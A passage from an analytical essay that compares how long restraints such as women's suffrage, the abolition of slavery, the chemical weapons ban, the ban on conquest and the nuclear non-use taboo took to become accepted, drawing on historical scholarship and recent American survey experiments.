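| Non-use of nuclear weapons | 1950 | No clear date | Not reached | 1950–1953, in Korea | Disputed |

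Several of these dates are matters of judgement, and moving one can change a duration by decades.

### Women's suffrage

Finnemore and Sikkink count the campaign for women's suffrage from the 1848 Seneca Falls meeting in the United States. In 1880 hardly any women anywhere could vote in a national election, according to Teele (2020) in *Women & the Vote*. The Isle of Man let women vote for its own parliament from 1881. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to follow. Britain and the United States, where much of the campaigning had begun, lagged ten to twenty years behind.

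Finnemore and Sikkink report that before 1930 no country gave women the vote unless suffrage organisations at home pressed hard for it, but that afterwards governments did so even without such pressure. Their evidence comes from *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997), which studied 133 countries between 1890 and 1990 and found that international influences became more important as national ones faded. Of all the cases, this one provides the best evidence for a tipping point, because countries' reasons for adopting the norm changed along with the speed at which they adopted it.

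The date of the tipping point is less certain. Teele counts more than thirty countries with women's suffrage by 1930, about half of all states, while Finnemore and Sikkink count only a third. Some of the difference may come from places that were not fully independent, but by her count women's suffrage reached a third of states before 1930 and began to spread rapidly in the 1910s.

Finnemore and Sikkink also give the cascade's length as twenty years in one passage and forty in another, without explaining the difference. A twenty-year cascade would have ended in 1950, when most of the states that then existed had given women the vote, and a forty-year one around 1970, by which time most of Africa had become independent. Swiss women did not get the vote until 1971, although Swiss men had gained a lasting right to vote in 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls meeting.

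Countries also adopted the norm for different reasons. Teele finds that a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage in 28 per cent of them, so the date of adoption reflects a foreign government's decision. In another 44 per cent, some men could already vote, and she argues that politicians extended the vote to women when they expected women to support their party. She found left, centre and right almost equally represented among the governments in power when 32 countries made the change. Conservatives in Chile, for example, hoped for the votes of Catholic women. Few restraints on weapons offer politicians such a direct reward.

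Ramirez and colleagues conclude that women's suffrage had become a "taken-for-granted feature of national citizenship" by 1990. Teele's research suggests that people writing new constitutions took it for granted earlier, about a century after Seneca Falls. She reports that since 1950, every new constitution that gave men the vote has given it to women on the same terms. Swiss voters, who already had a working system that excluded women, took two decades longer to accept the change. People designing new institutions can therefore take a norm for granted while people running old ones still resist it.

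Women's suffrage also has a safeguard that restraints lack, because a politician who wants to take the vote away from women has to win an election in which they can vote.

### Slavery and the slave trade

British abolitionists began an organised campaign against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later. Britain had a lot to lose. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, calculate that British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar, which depended on slave labour.

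British politicians expected other countries to follow Britain quickly in banning the slave trade, but for decades few did. When some governments agreed to stop trading, slave traders sailed under other countries' flags. Between 1811 and 1850 they still shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic every decade. Britain kept its ban even though, in the first 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

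Britain also set out to stop other countries' slave trading. The Royal Navy patrolled the coasts of Africa and the Americas, and British diplomats bribed or threatened governments that allowed the trade. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign killed about 5,000 Britons, mostly through disease, and cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. The campaign also led to a short war with Brazil in 1850 and years of bad relations with France, whose public resented British searches of French ships. Under British pressure, Brazil began to enforce its own ban in 1850 and Cuba in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain's direct efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade.

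They trace this persistence largely to domestic politics. Many abolitionists were Protestant Dissenters, who stood outside the Church of England and saw the slave trade as part of a wider corruption in English life. At several points the abolitionists succeeded because a mainstream party needed their support in Parliament. With a different balance of parties the ban might have come much later, so the twenty years from 1787 to 1807 are not a good measure of how long a moral argument naturally takes to persuade a country.

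International opinion shifted more slowly. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a growing consensus, especially from the mid-1840s, that slavery was a crime against humanity. In 1890, 103 years after the British campaign began, 17 governments, including those of the Ottoman Empire, Persia and Zanzibar, agreed in Brussels on measures to suppress what remained of the slave trade.

Ending slavery itself took longer. British campaigners founded a society for its gradual abolition in 1823, and Parliament passed an emancipation law ten years later. France freed the slaves in its colonies in 1848, most of the South American republics that still had slavery abolished it in the 1850s, and the United States did so in 1865 after a civil war. Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish it, in 1888. Saudi Arabia and North Yemen abolished slavery in 1962, and Oman did so in 1970, just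 after a new sultan deposed his father. Mauritania was the last country to abolish it, in 1981, 158 years after the British society was founded and 194 years after the first campaign against the slave trade began.

Progress against slavery was not steady. Peru legalised the import of slaves again in 1835. In the 1940s Germany and Japan, facing severe labour shortages, forced millions of people to work for their war efforts despite the international Slavery Convention of 1926.

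Even 1981 may be too early an end date. In *Antislavery in domestic legislation*, Schwarz and Allain (2021) distinguish abolition, which removes the laws that let one person own another, from prohibition, which makes it a crime to treat someone as property. They searched the laws of all 193 UN member states and found that 94 (49 per cent) appeared to have no criminal law against slavery or the slave trade. Mauritania did not make slavery a crime until 2007. States that had ratified the relevant treaties were no more likely to have such laws than states that had not.

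Slavery-like practices are not rare, so those gaps are weak evidence that the norm is settled, even though a legislature may see no need to forbid what it thinks nobody would do. UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022) reports an international estimate that 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021 and 22 million in forced marriages. Governments now take it for granted that the law cannot recognise one person as another's property, but they have not stopped employers and families from treating people that way, and some have made little effort to.

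### Chemical weapons

The ban on chemical weapons began with governments rather than a popular campaign. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, delegates from the leading powers agreed not to use projectiles whose purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The American Legion (2013) points out that this was easy to accept because no army yet relied on such weapons. The promise was also easy to escape, since it applied only in wars between the countries that had made it and lapsed if any other country joined the war (both clauses are quoted in NDU Press, 2020).

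The rule failed its first serious test 16 years later, in April 1915, when German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders in their trenches. According to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, this got around the declaration, which covered only projectiles. Other armies soon used gas too, and before long they were firing it in shells.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed that gap by banning the use of poison gas in war however an army delivered it. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* explains that governments could still make and store the weapons, and that many reserved the right to use them in reply to a chemical attack or against a country outside the treaty. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. Italy, which had ratified it, used gas in its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

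Yet in the Second World War the armies fighting in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield, although they had large stocks and were fighting for survival. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint, so it does not show that the norm had taken hold in the 14 years between the protocol and the outbreak of war. Japan used gas in China, as Italy had in Ethiopia, and neither country could reply in kind. The German government murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps. That the use of gas depended so much on whether the victims could retaliate suggests that officials did not find it unthinkable.

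Many of the officers who held back from using gas in Europe had served in the trenches as young men and knew what it did. The restraint therefore held while people who remembered gas as an ordinary weapon were still in charge. This counts against the idea that a restraint has to wait for leaders with no such memory, though these leaders also remembered the suffering gas caused.

Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, went further than the Geneva Protocol by banning possession and requiring inspections to check that members complied. It opened 94 years after the Hague declaration and 68 years after the protocol, and almost every state has since joined.

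Scholars disagree about why governments singled out these weapons. Price (1995), in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, looks to the meanings people attached to them. In Finnemore and Sikkink's summary of his view, chemical weapons are no more terrible than many others, but campaigners could link them to poison, which armies had long regarded as forbidden. The historian Christopher Capozzola, interviewed by MIT News (2013), traces the objection to ancient ideas of poison as a treacherous way to fight. On that view, the count should start long before 1899, and 94 years is only the time it took to turn an old prejudice into an effective treaty.

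Chemical weapons still had a special status during the Syrian civil war. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* recounts that President Obama warned the Syrian government he would hold it accountable if it used them, when the war had already killed an estimated 60,000 people by other means. The government used them despite the warning.

The latest breach is in Ukraine, where a Ukrainian investigation, helped by the body that oversees the convention, found in November 2026 that Russia had used tear gas against Ukrainian troops (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026). Police may use tear gas on crowds, but the convention forbids it in combat. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that officials from 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop. This reaction shows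 that the norm exists. But the 34 countries are fewer than a fifth of the convention's members, and Russia would not have needed urging if its government took the ban for granted.

### Territorial conquest

Many scholars date the norm against taking territory by force to the 20th century. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, gives President Woodrow Wilson some of the credit. In 1918, Wilson called for guarantees of territorial integrity for large and small states alike, a position that was easier for the United States to take because it had finished its own expansion. The United Nations Charter made the ban general 27 years later, in 1945.

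*Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) reproduces the political scientist Mark Zacher's count of territorial conflicts. From 1648 to 1945, 75 of 92 conflicts (82 per cent) ended with territory changing hands. From 1946 to 2000, only 12 of 40 did (30 per cent). At first glance, this drop suggests that the restraint on taking territory was very successful.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, doubts that the norm against conquest caused the change. Using fuller data, he finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to seize parts of them remained far more common than scholars had thought. Governments increasingly chose small places with few inhabitants and no garrison, then tried to avoid a war over them. If the norm had caused the change, these small seizures should have declined too. Altman concludes that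 governments are avoiding war more than conquest. On his evidence, a historian who dated the norm's internalization to 1945 would be mistaking the avoidance of war for acceptance of the norm.

Goettlich objects to the starting date instead. He finds that European states never conquered territory from each other's formally established colonies between 1815 and 1914, although they subjugated other peoples with great violence and still fought over land in Europe. In the previous century, four of the 29 wars between Europeans had been over colonies. Russia and Britain stepped back from war over an Afghan border district in 1885, as Britain and France did at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898. The restraint lasted 99 years, until a war that had started in Europe spread to the colonies.

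That is a long time for a norm to last before failing, and the present ban on conquest is only 81 years old. Russia is fighting to conquer parts of Ukraine, and the American president has threatened to take over Canada and Greenland. Goettlich expects governments to change how they apply the ban rather than give it up. Either way, leaders of major powers are openly discussing conquest again, so the ban is not taken for granted, even by the loosest test.

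### Whether norms now spread faster

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms changed faster in the late twentieth century. They compare women's suffrage, which took eighty years to emerge as a norm, with the norm against violence towards women, which went from emerging to spreading rapidly among states in under twenty. Their proposed reasons are better communications, closer ties between countries and the growth of international organisations, above all the United Nations. They present this as a hypothesis and admit that the evidence is inconclusive.

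Much of the difference depends on the starting date. Suffrage took only 26 years to reach its tipping point, counted from the first international campaign. The norm against violence towards women looks fast because it is counted from the international campaign of the 1970s and 1980s. Counting from the campaigners in Victorian Britain who demanded legal protection for beaten wives would give more than a century.

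The finishing dates also mark different kinds of change. A country that adopts women's suffrage has to let women vote, but a government can agree to a policy in principle without carrying it out. Weldon and Htun, writing for The Society Pages, report that more than 180 governments have agreed in principle on how to reduce violence against women. But in the 70 countries they studied between 1975 and 2005, governments acted at very different times and some did much less than others. The UN's 1979 convention on women's rights did not make violence a priority, while a regional treaty in 1994 and a UN conference in 1995 did. International recognition took about 15 years, and on this evidence changing what governments did took longer.

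The comparison rests on only two cases, but a few others also point towards faster adoption. The clearest is human trafficking, which a UN protocol of 2000 required states to make a crime. About two decades later, Schwarz and Allain found that 185 of 193 states had done so, but only 99 had criminal laws against slavery, 95 years after the Slavery Convention. The landmine campaign reached a treaty in five years.

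But the trafficking protocol built on much older efforts. European governments signed an agreement against the trade in women for prostitution in 1904, and the campaign against slavery began well before that. Finnemore and Sikkink note that new norms spread more easily when campaigners can attach them to established ones. Campaigners against female genital cutting made little progress while the practice was called circumcision, and did much better once they described it as violence against women. So recent norms may spread faster partly because earlier campaigns established the norms they build on. A restraint on something new would have less to build on. Recent norms also look faster because the slower campaigns of the same years have not finished yet.

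These figures measure adoption, so they don't show that people now internalize norms any faster. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that a norm can spread quickly without being deeply internalized.

### What sped some cases up

War and defeat brought several of the largest advances in these restraints. Women's suffrage spread fast in Europe in the 1910s and again around the end of the Second World War. Civil war ended slavery in the United States, the Geneva Protocol followed the gas attacks of the First World War, and the general ban on conquest followed the defeat of Germany and Japan. Finnemore and Sikkink think that wars discredit the losing side's ideas and make people look for new ones. Wars also give the winners the power to impose rules. But wars have also broken restraints, as the gas attack at Ypres and the forced labour of the 1940s show.

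Of these restraints, the ban on the slave trade depended most on enforcement by a great power. Without the Royal Navy, the trade would probably have lasted much longer, because other countries profited when Britain withdrew from it. Even with the strongest navy in the world, Britain needed sixty years to end the trade. It also had no rival that could stop it, so a government trying to impose a restraint on an equally powerful state could not rely on the same method.

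A clear rule helps because everyone can see when someone breaks it. The 1899 declaration covered only gas projectiles, which gave the German army an excuse in 1915. The Geneva rule was broader and left less room for excuses. Rules against conquest have worked better against openly annexing whole countries than against seizing a small island or an empty strip of border. But the Geneva rule's clarity was not enough to prevent gas attacks in Ethiopia or China, where the attackers had little to fear.

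### What the durations support

Three of the seven norms in the table are now largely taken for granted. Women's suffrage took about 123 years from the first organised demand to near-universal formal acceptance, the ban on the slave trade about 103, and the abolition of legal slavery about 158. The shortest estimate for any of them to become taken for granted is about a century, for women's suffrage, from Seneca Falls to the constitutions of the 1950s, and it applies only to the people who wrote new constitutions. Three successes are too few for a useful average, and they leave out the campaigns that failed.

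A century is long enough for the entire adult population to change, so these cases fit the view that restraints become taken for granted only as generations are replaced, but they do not show that replacement was the cause. People are born and die at a fairly steady rate, so if replacement had determined the timing, one would expect fairly steady change. Women's suffrage came in bursts, around the two world wars and again as African colonies became independent. Slow changes in opinion could still change one country's law suddenly, when supporters become a majority. It is much harder to explain why countries with such different populations would reach that point together, unless wars, conquerors and the example of other states had decided the timing.

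Restraints also began to work long before people took them for granted. Britain gave up the slave trade 20 years after the first campaign against it, and kept to that decision while its rivals grew richer. Armies in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, which began 14 years after the Geneva Protocol, at least partly because they feared retaliation.

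## The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945

The restraint on nuclear weapons has an unusually clear beginning. No rule applied specifically to atomic bombs when the United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945. Scholars can also read American officials' private discussions from the early decades. Much less is known about what Soviet and Chinese leaders thought, so this history mostly covers the American side.

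### From an ordinary bomb to a last resort

In 1945 most American leaders saw the atomic bombings as a continuation of earlier air raids, such as the one that had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo that March. About 86 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. Tannenwald finds two precedents, city bombing and poison gas, for how people might later treat the bomb. The air force planned to drop it on enemy cities in the next war. But a group of scientists on the bomb project had suggested in June 1945 that the public might come to reject it, as it had rejected poison gas. Officials worried about that comparison once reports of radiation deaths arrived from Japan, and the War Department played down the evidence.

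President Truman set the bomb apart from other weapons. After seeing reports and photographs from Japan, he halted atomic attacks on 10 August 1945, telling his cabinet that the thought of "wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible". In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces, and kept the decision to use them for himself. In 1948 a United Nations commission put atomic bombs in a new category, weapons of mass destruction, alongside chemical and biological weapons. The distinction between nuclear and ordinary weapons therefore existed before there was any tradition of not using nuclear weapons. Eisenhower and Dulles complained of a taboo in 1953, less than eight years after the bomb was last used.

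The American government tried to end the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. From 1953 until about 1958, Secretary of State Dulles argued in speeches and articles that the distinction was false. In December 1954, during a crisis with China over two offshore islands, he told reporters that the United States would gradually come to use atomic weapons as conventional ones on the battlefield. That month NATO adopted a plan to answer a Soviet conventional attack with small nuclear weapons, and the United States shipped large numbers of them to Europe.

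The campaign failed. In May 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see it as "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". A year later Eisenhower thought that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed his policy of massive retaliation. Neither man shared the taboo, and Dulles still expected opinion to change eventually.

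President Kennedy's government, which took office in 1961, wanted stronger conventional forces so that it could rely less on nuclear ones. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, found nuclear use largely "unthinkable", for moral as well as military reasons. NATO's strategy still threatened first use, but both men let it be known that they would never advise a president to order it. They also had electronic locks fitted to the weapons to prevent an unauthorised launch.

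After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, governments began to write parts of the restraint into agreements. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963. According to Tannenwald, the United States first accepted a legal limit on its own use of the weapons in 1967, when it joined an agreement that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone. In 1978 the nuclear powers promised not to use the weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

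The option of using nuclear weapons played little part in later wars. President Nixon talked about using one on North Vietnam, but Tannenwald thinks Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger knew that other people's beliefs ruled it out. The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan as if it had no nuclear weapons. The historian Avner Cohen finds that Israel's leaders were reluctant, partly for moral reasons, to consider using theirs even in the 1973 war, when their country's survival seemed to be at stake.

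### What produced the restraint

Tannenwald credits four things: pressure from the public, rivalry between the great powers, the choices of individual leaders and the habit of non-use itself.

Public pressure is the best documented influence, because officials who wanted it to stop kept records of it. Protest spread after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, as people learned that fallout could cause cancer. Scientists had already found radioactive strontium in milk products. Campaigners circulated petitions and sailed into test zones, and the doctor Albert Schweitzer broadcast appeals against testing. In 1955 an American intelligence estimate reported growing pressure on governments to make sure nobody used nuclear weapons in war. By August 1958 Eisenhower was telling his advisers that the new bombs were less powerful than world opinion, and that year the United States joined a moratorium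 on tests.

The Soviet Union encouraged this feeling because it had a larger conventional army than the West and would have lost less from a ban on nuclear weapons, which it proposed repeatedly in the 1940s and 1950s. Soviet propaganda alone had little direct effect in Washington, where officials responded by defending the weapons more firmly. But Tannenwald thinks the propaganda worked because Western protesters and many poorer countries were also calling for a ban.

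Truman, McNamara and Rusk are her main examples of leaders whose choices mattered. She suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed differently, or not at all. If she is right, the timing was partly luck.

A habit of non-use could form whatever the original motive for restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, in 1954 to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, or in the crises over Taiwan's islands. With each case, using them would have been a bigger break with the past. After Korea, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already worried that non-use there had set a precedent.

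### How many years it took

The table uses the same kinds of markers as for the other restraints. It counts from the bombing of Hiroshima and from the Stockholm petition, the first mass demand for a ban.

| Marker | Date | Years from 1945 | Years from 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hard test survived, in Korea | 1950–1953 | 5–8 | 0–3 |
| Most Americans oppose first use | Mid-1950s | About 10 | About 5 |
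| The campaign to make use normal has failed | About 1960 | 15 | 10 |
| UN General Assembly begins calling for a ban on use | 1961 | 16 | 11 |
| United States accepts a legal limit on use | 1967 | 22 | 17 |
| Nuclear powers promise not to attack non-nuclear treaty members | 1978 | 33 | 28 |
| All nuclear powers accept a treaty against use | Not reached | More than 81 | More than 76 |
| Officials no longer list nuclear use as an option | Not reached | More than 81 | More than 76 |

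Judging by the middle rows of the table, this restraint was one of the fastest on record to develop. In about 15 years, a weapon that most Americans were glad to have used became one that a president felt unable to use. The last two rows show how much of the process is unfinished. Tannenwald accepts that governments would stop preparing to use nuclear weapons if their use were unthinkable in all circumstances. In her view, governments have ruled out almost every use except as a last resort, and have gradually narrowed what counts as a last resort.

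Generational replacement does not easily explain the speed of the early change. Assuming the even rate of replacement used in earlier sections, about a quarter of American adults in 1960 had turned 18 since Hiroshima. Many of the rest must have formed a view of nuclear weapons as adults, as one might expect with something so new. Truman, for example, was 61 when he ordered the bombings and then recoiled from ordering more.

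The change of leaders mattered, since Eisenhower and Dulles never accepted the taboo and their successors did. But McNamara was 29 and Rusk 36 when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, so they had not grown up with the restraint any more than Eisenhower had. An election brought them to power, decades before anyone born after 1945 could have held such a post.

### Taboo, tradition or deterrence

These dates mean less if no taboo exists. Governments may instead have held back only because they feared nuclear retaliation. That fear explains much of the restraint between Washington and Moscow from the late 1950s, when each could destroy the other, but less of the restraint before then or in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, so deterrence may have played some part there. The Afghan guerrillas could not have answered a Soviet strike with nuclear weapons,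 but they also offered few targets worth a nuclear weapon. Such cases suggest that deterrence was not the only restraint, but they do not show that any other restraint was moral.

In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul instead describes an informal tradition, which leaders keep up largely because breaking it would damage their country's reputation. Sagan describes a similar prudential tradition but adds the fear of setting a precedent. Dulles's remark about Germany fits this reading well, since he was worried about how the United States would look. Tannenwald replies that leaders talked about obligation as well as risk. Rusk later wrote that Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations if they had used the weapons again.

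The archives are unlikely to settle whether prudence or moral conviction kept leaders from using nuclear weapons, because the same official often had both kinds of reason. Eisenhower held back out of prudence, and part of his concern was other people's moral revulsion. He would not have had that concern if everyone else had been motivated only by prudence.

If a taboo has taken hold, each decade should make the next leader less likely to think of breaking it. If the restraint is instead a tradition that rests on prudence, leaders weigh the costs and benefits again in every crisis, and 81 years of non-use would not stop one who thought the benefits of a nuclear attack outweighed the costs. Tannenwald acknowledges that even the nuclear taboo is more fragile than most. Many people can break the taboo on incest without weakening it, because their acts are mostly secret and the rest of society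 still condemns them. By contrast, a nuclear attack would be public, and the community of states is small.

### What Americans say they would do

Survey researchers have tried to find out whether ordinary people feel a taboo against using nuclear weapons. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), an early experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, found only a weak aversion among Americans. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Most who opposed nuclear use seemed to fear setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies.

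In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated Truman's choice in a modern setting. In July 2015 they showed a representative sample of Americans a fictional news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the fighting in the scenario has already killed more than 10,000 American troops, and a ground invasion would probably kill another 20,000. The president could instead attack an Iranian city from the air. The versions of this attack included nuclear strikes that would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians and a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

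Sixty per cent of Americans would have approved of killing 2 million civilians with a nuclear weapon, according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Yet in a poll Sagan commissioned that year, only 46 per cent thought bombing Japan had been the right thing to do. Many people seem to disapprove of nuclear use in general but accept it when the alternative is the death of their own country's soldiers. Sagan called public support for protecting civilians in war "shallow and easily overcome".

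For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues gave 2,957 American adults versions of the Iran story in autumn 2024. Participants had to choose between continuing a ground war, which the United States would win anyway, and ending it with a nuclear strike. Each person saw either one figure for the American troops who would die without the strike, from 100 to 40,000, or no figure.

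When the story gave no figure for troop deaths, 13.8 per cent of participants preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. When it gave a figure of 40,000, 50 per cent did. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. More than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers. These figures are lower than the 60 per cent found in 2015, but they do not show that Americans have become more restrained. Slovic and colleagues asked which option people preferred, and a person can approve of a strike without preferring it. They also used paid volunteers from an online panel, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

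People who had seen only the larger strike became more willing to choose a nuclear attack when the researchers added the smaller one, which looked like the lesser evil by comparison.

Support also depended on people's general outlook. Slovic and colleagues counted how many of eight views each person held, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people who held one or none. Overall, 43.5 per cent of Republicans and 20.6 per cent of Democrats chose the smaller strike, but among the most punitive people in each party the figures were 46.9 and 46.7 per cent.

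If views about punishment are as stable as most views in the panel surveys, part of the public's attitude to nuclear use will change slowly. But the 36-point rise as troop losses grew suggests a crisis could change many people's minds within days.

An argument can also reduce support for nuclear use. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 experiment in which Sagan and Valentino gave people arguments for and against nuclear use together, as they might hear them in a real debate. Most arguments had little effect once people had heard the reply, except the warning that an American strike would encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Moral and legal arguments had much less effect. This favours Sagan's view of the restraint over Tannenwald's, at least among the American public.

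Americans may not condemn nuclear use by other countries as strongly as the idea of a taboo implies. Kish reports in *Could "No Nukes!" Be a Historical Artifact?* that, in a 2021 survey by the political scientist Joshua Schwartz, Americans were more supportive than one might expect of nuclear use by foreign governments as well as their own.

These experiments can only partly test whether people take a restraint for granted, because the researchers put nuclear use on a short list of options and asked people to consider it. In the Iran scenario, participants could not choose to negotiate or accept a stalemate. A person might never think of a nuclear strike unprompted and still choose one from the list.

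### The public does not decide

The usual reply to the surveys is that the public does not order nuclear strikes. In the United States only the president can order them, under the arrangement that Truman began. Sagan and Valentino's conclusion is narrower than some accounts of their work suggest. They think public opinion is unlikely to stop a president who is considering nuclear use, which leaves open whether a president would consider it.

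That is still a significant change from the 1950s, when Eisenhower saw opinion at home and abroad as one of the main obstacles to using nuclear weapons. If voters would now support a strike, the restraint depends more on what officials believe. In a real crisis, the public would also hear from generals, allies and former officials, who could change many minds in either direction.

Surveys of people with military training better reflect the views of those who would advise on a nuclear strike or carry out the order. Researchers at UMass Amherst found that Americans with such training were more likely than others to mention the risk of nuclear retaliation and the danger of weakening the norm of non-use. The general public worried more about mass starvation, fire and radiation. In another study, summarised in World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces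 Americans’ Support*, people with military experience were more supportive of conventional strikes than others were, but less supportive of nuclear ones.

This fits Kutz's claim that professionals absorb restraints on force most deeply, and his worry about the politicians above them applies here too. Military training is a rough proxy for high office, since most people who have had it never advise a president. Slovic and colleagues see no reason to think leaders are immune to the habits of mind they found in the public.

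Tannenwald told Washington Monthly, for *Nuclear Testing*, that the most important restraint on using nuclear weapons is "the fact that we think of them as different from conventional ...". On this view, the restraint can hold even if many voters would accept nuclear use, because planners who put nuclear weapons in a separate category have to make a special case for using them.

### As the memory of 1945 fades

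Anyone who was 18 in August 1945 is now about 99, and President Trump was born ten months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If Mannheim was right about the binding power of first-hand memories, the restraint on using nuclear weapons could weaken as the survivors die.

The study that World BEYOND War summarises gives this some experimental support. Vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack made Americans less willing to support one. Without that information, substantial numbers were willing, sometimes a majority. But if written information has that effect, people do not need to have been alive in 1945 to be influenced by it. Tannenwald describes how memorials and annual ceremonies, such as those in Hiroshima, pass the memory on. How well they do so depends on whether each generation takes notice of them.

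The history also counts against the idea that the restraint rests simply on memories of Hiroshima. Those memories were freshest when most Americans approved of the bombing and Eisenhower's officials wanted to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary. The restraint grew stronger as time passed. Fear of fallout from the tests of the 1950s seems to have done more to spread it, and the memory of that fear is fading too. Someone who was 18 when the atmospheric test ban was signed in 1963 is now 81.

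American approval of the 1945 bombings fell from about 86 per cent in 1945 to slightly more than 50 per cent in 1994. Generational replacement alone could explain the fall. Assuming an even rate of replacement, nearly four-fifths of adults in 1994 had turned 18 since the bombings. Approval would have fallen to the 1994 level if a little over 40 per cent of these newer adults approved and no older adults changed their minds.

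The latest fall in American support for the atomic bombings looks too fast to be explained by generational replacement alone. Beyond Nuclear's *Americans still justify Hiroshima/Nagaski bombings* reports a 2025 Pew survey in which 35 per cent of adults thought the bombings justified, 31 per cent did not and a third were unsure. Ten years earlier, 56 per cent had thought them justified. Replacement could account for at most 16 of those 21 points. Some adults may have changed their minds, but the wording of the question and the answers offered also affect such figures. Sagan's poll and Pew's earlier one, taken in the same year, differed by ten points.

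Views differed widely by age in the 2025 survey. According to *New Poll Finds More Americans Question Atomic Bombings of 1945*, 48 per cent of people aged 65 and over thought the bombings justified. Among those under 30, 27 per cent thought them justified and 44 per cent thought them unjustified. Older people were also more willing to support a nuclear strike in the 2015 Iran experiment.

The oldest respondents in these surveys are the least opposed to nuclear use, whereas the fading-memory argument predicts that they would be the most opposed. The surveys are an imperfect test of that argument, because a 70-year-old in 2015 was born in the year of the bombings and remembered the Cold War but not Hiroshima. A single survey also cannot separate the effect of a person's age from the effect of when they were born.

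Views of the past are also a poor guide to what people would do in a new war. In the 2025 survey, 51 per cent of men but only 20 per cent of women thought the 1945 bombings justified. Yet in the Iran experiments of 2024, women were more likely than men to choose a nuclear strike whenever the story specified how many American troops would otherwise die. When it gave no number, men were more likely to choose one. Slovic and colleagues think women were more concerned about protecting the troops. Young people who disapprove of the Hiroshima bombing could likewise support a nuclear strike to save American troops.

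Surveys about the usefulness of nuclear weapons are even harder to interpret. El Baz and Kafura's *Generational Attitudes in a New Nuclear Age* found that Millennials and members of Generation Z, roughly those born since 1981, were less likely than older Americans to say that nuclear weapons make the country safer. Only 15 per cent of Generation Z thought the weapons had been very effective in preventing conflict, but 63 per cent thought them at least somewhat effective, almost the same as the 64 per cent of Generation X, the generation before Millennials. Most people in every generation said they did not know enough about nuclear weapons to judge how the weapons affected them.

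Doubting that a weapon is useful is different from thinking its use is forbidden. A young voter who sees no point in nuclear weapons might support a strike once a general explains what it would achieve, and people in the 2013 experiment responded to military advantage. Someone can also believe that nuclear weapons prevent wars and still regard using them as unthinkable.

In a YouGov survey, by contrast, younger Americans were more likely than older ones to think that nuclear weapons promote safety, and more supportive of using them in a pre-emptive attack. Because these results conflict, nobody can safely forecast whether the next generation of American voters will strengthen or weaken the restraint.

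### New threats and new fears

Recent events have given younger people nuclear fears of their own. Russia had already lowered its stated threshold for nuclear use in 2000, when it said it might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. In February 2022, days after invading Ukraine, President Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert, and in 2024 he widened the conditions for using them. President Biden had ruled out sending American troops to Ukraine, to avoid a direct conflict that might become nuclear. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other with missiles and aircraft in May 2025. In 2026, New START ended and the Pentagon reviewed its nuclear strategy.

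None of these episodes led to nuclear use, so the restraint on behaviour has survived. But Tannenwald warned in 2005 that the taboo could weaken if nuclear powers relied on threats as a tool of policy or found new roles for the weapons, and both have since happened. A leader who makes a nuclear threat relies on others believing the weapons could be used. The taboo may still give such threats some of their force, because a threat to do something unthinkable is especially frightening.

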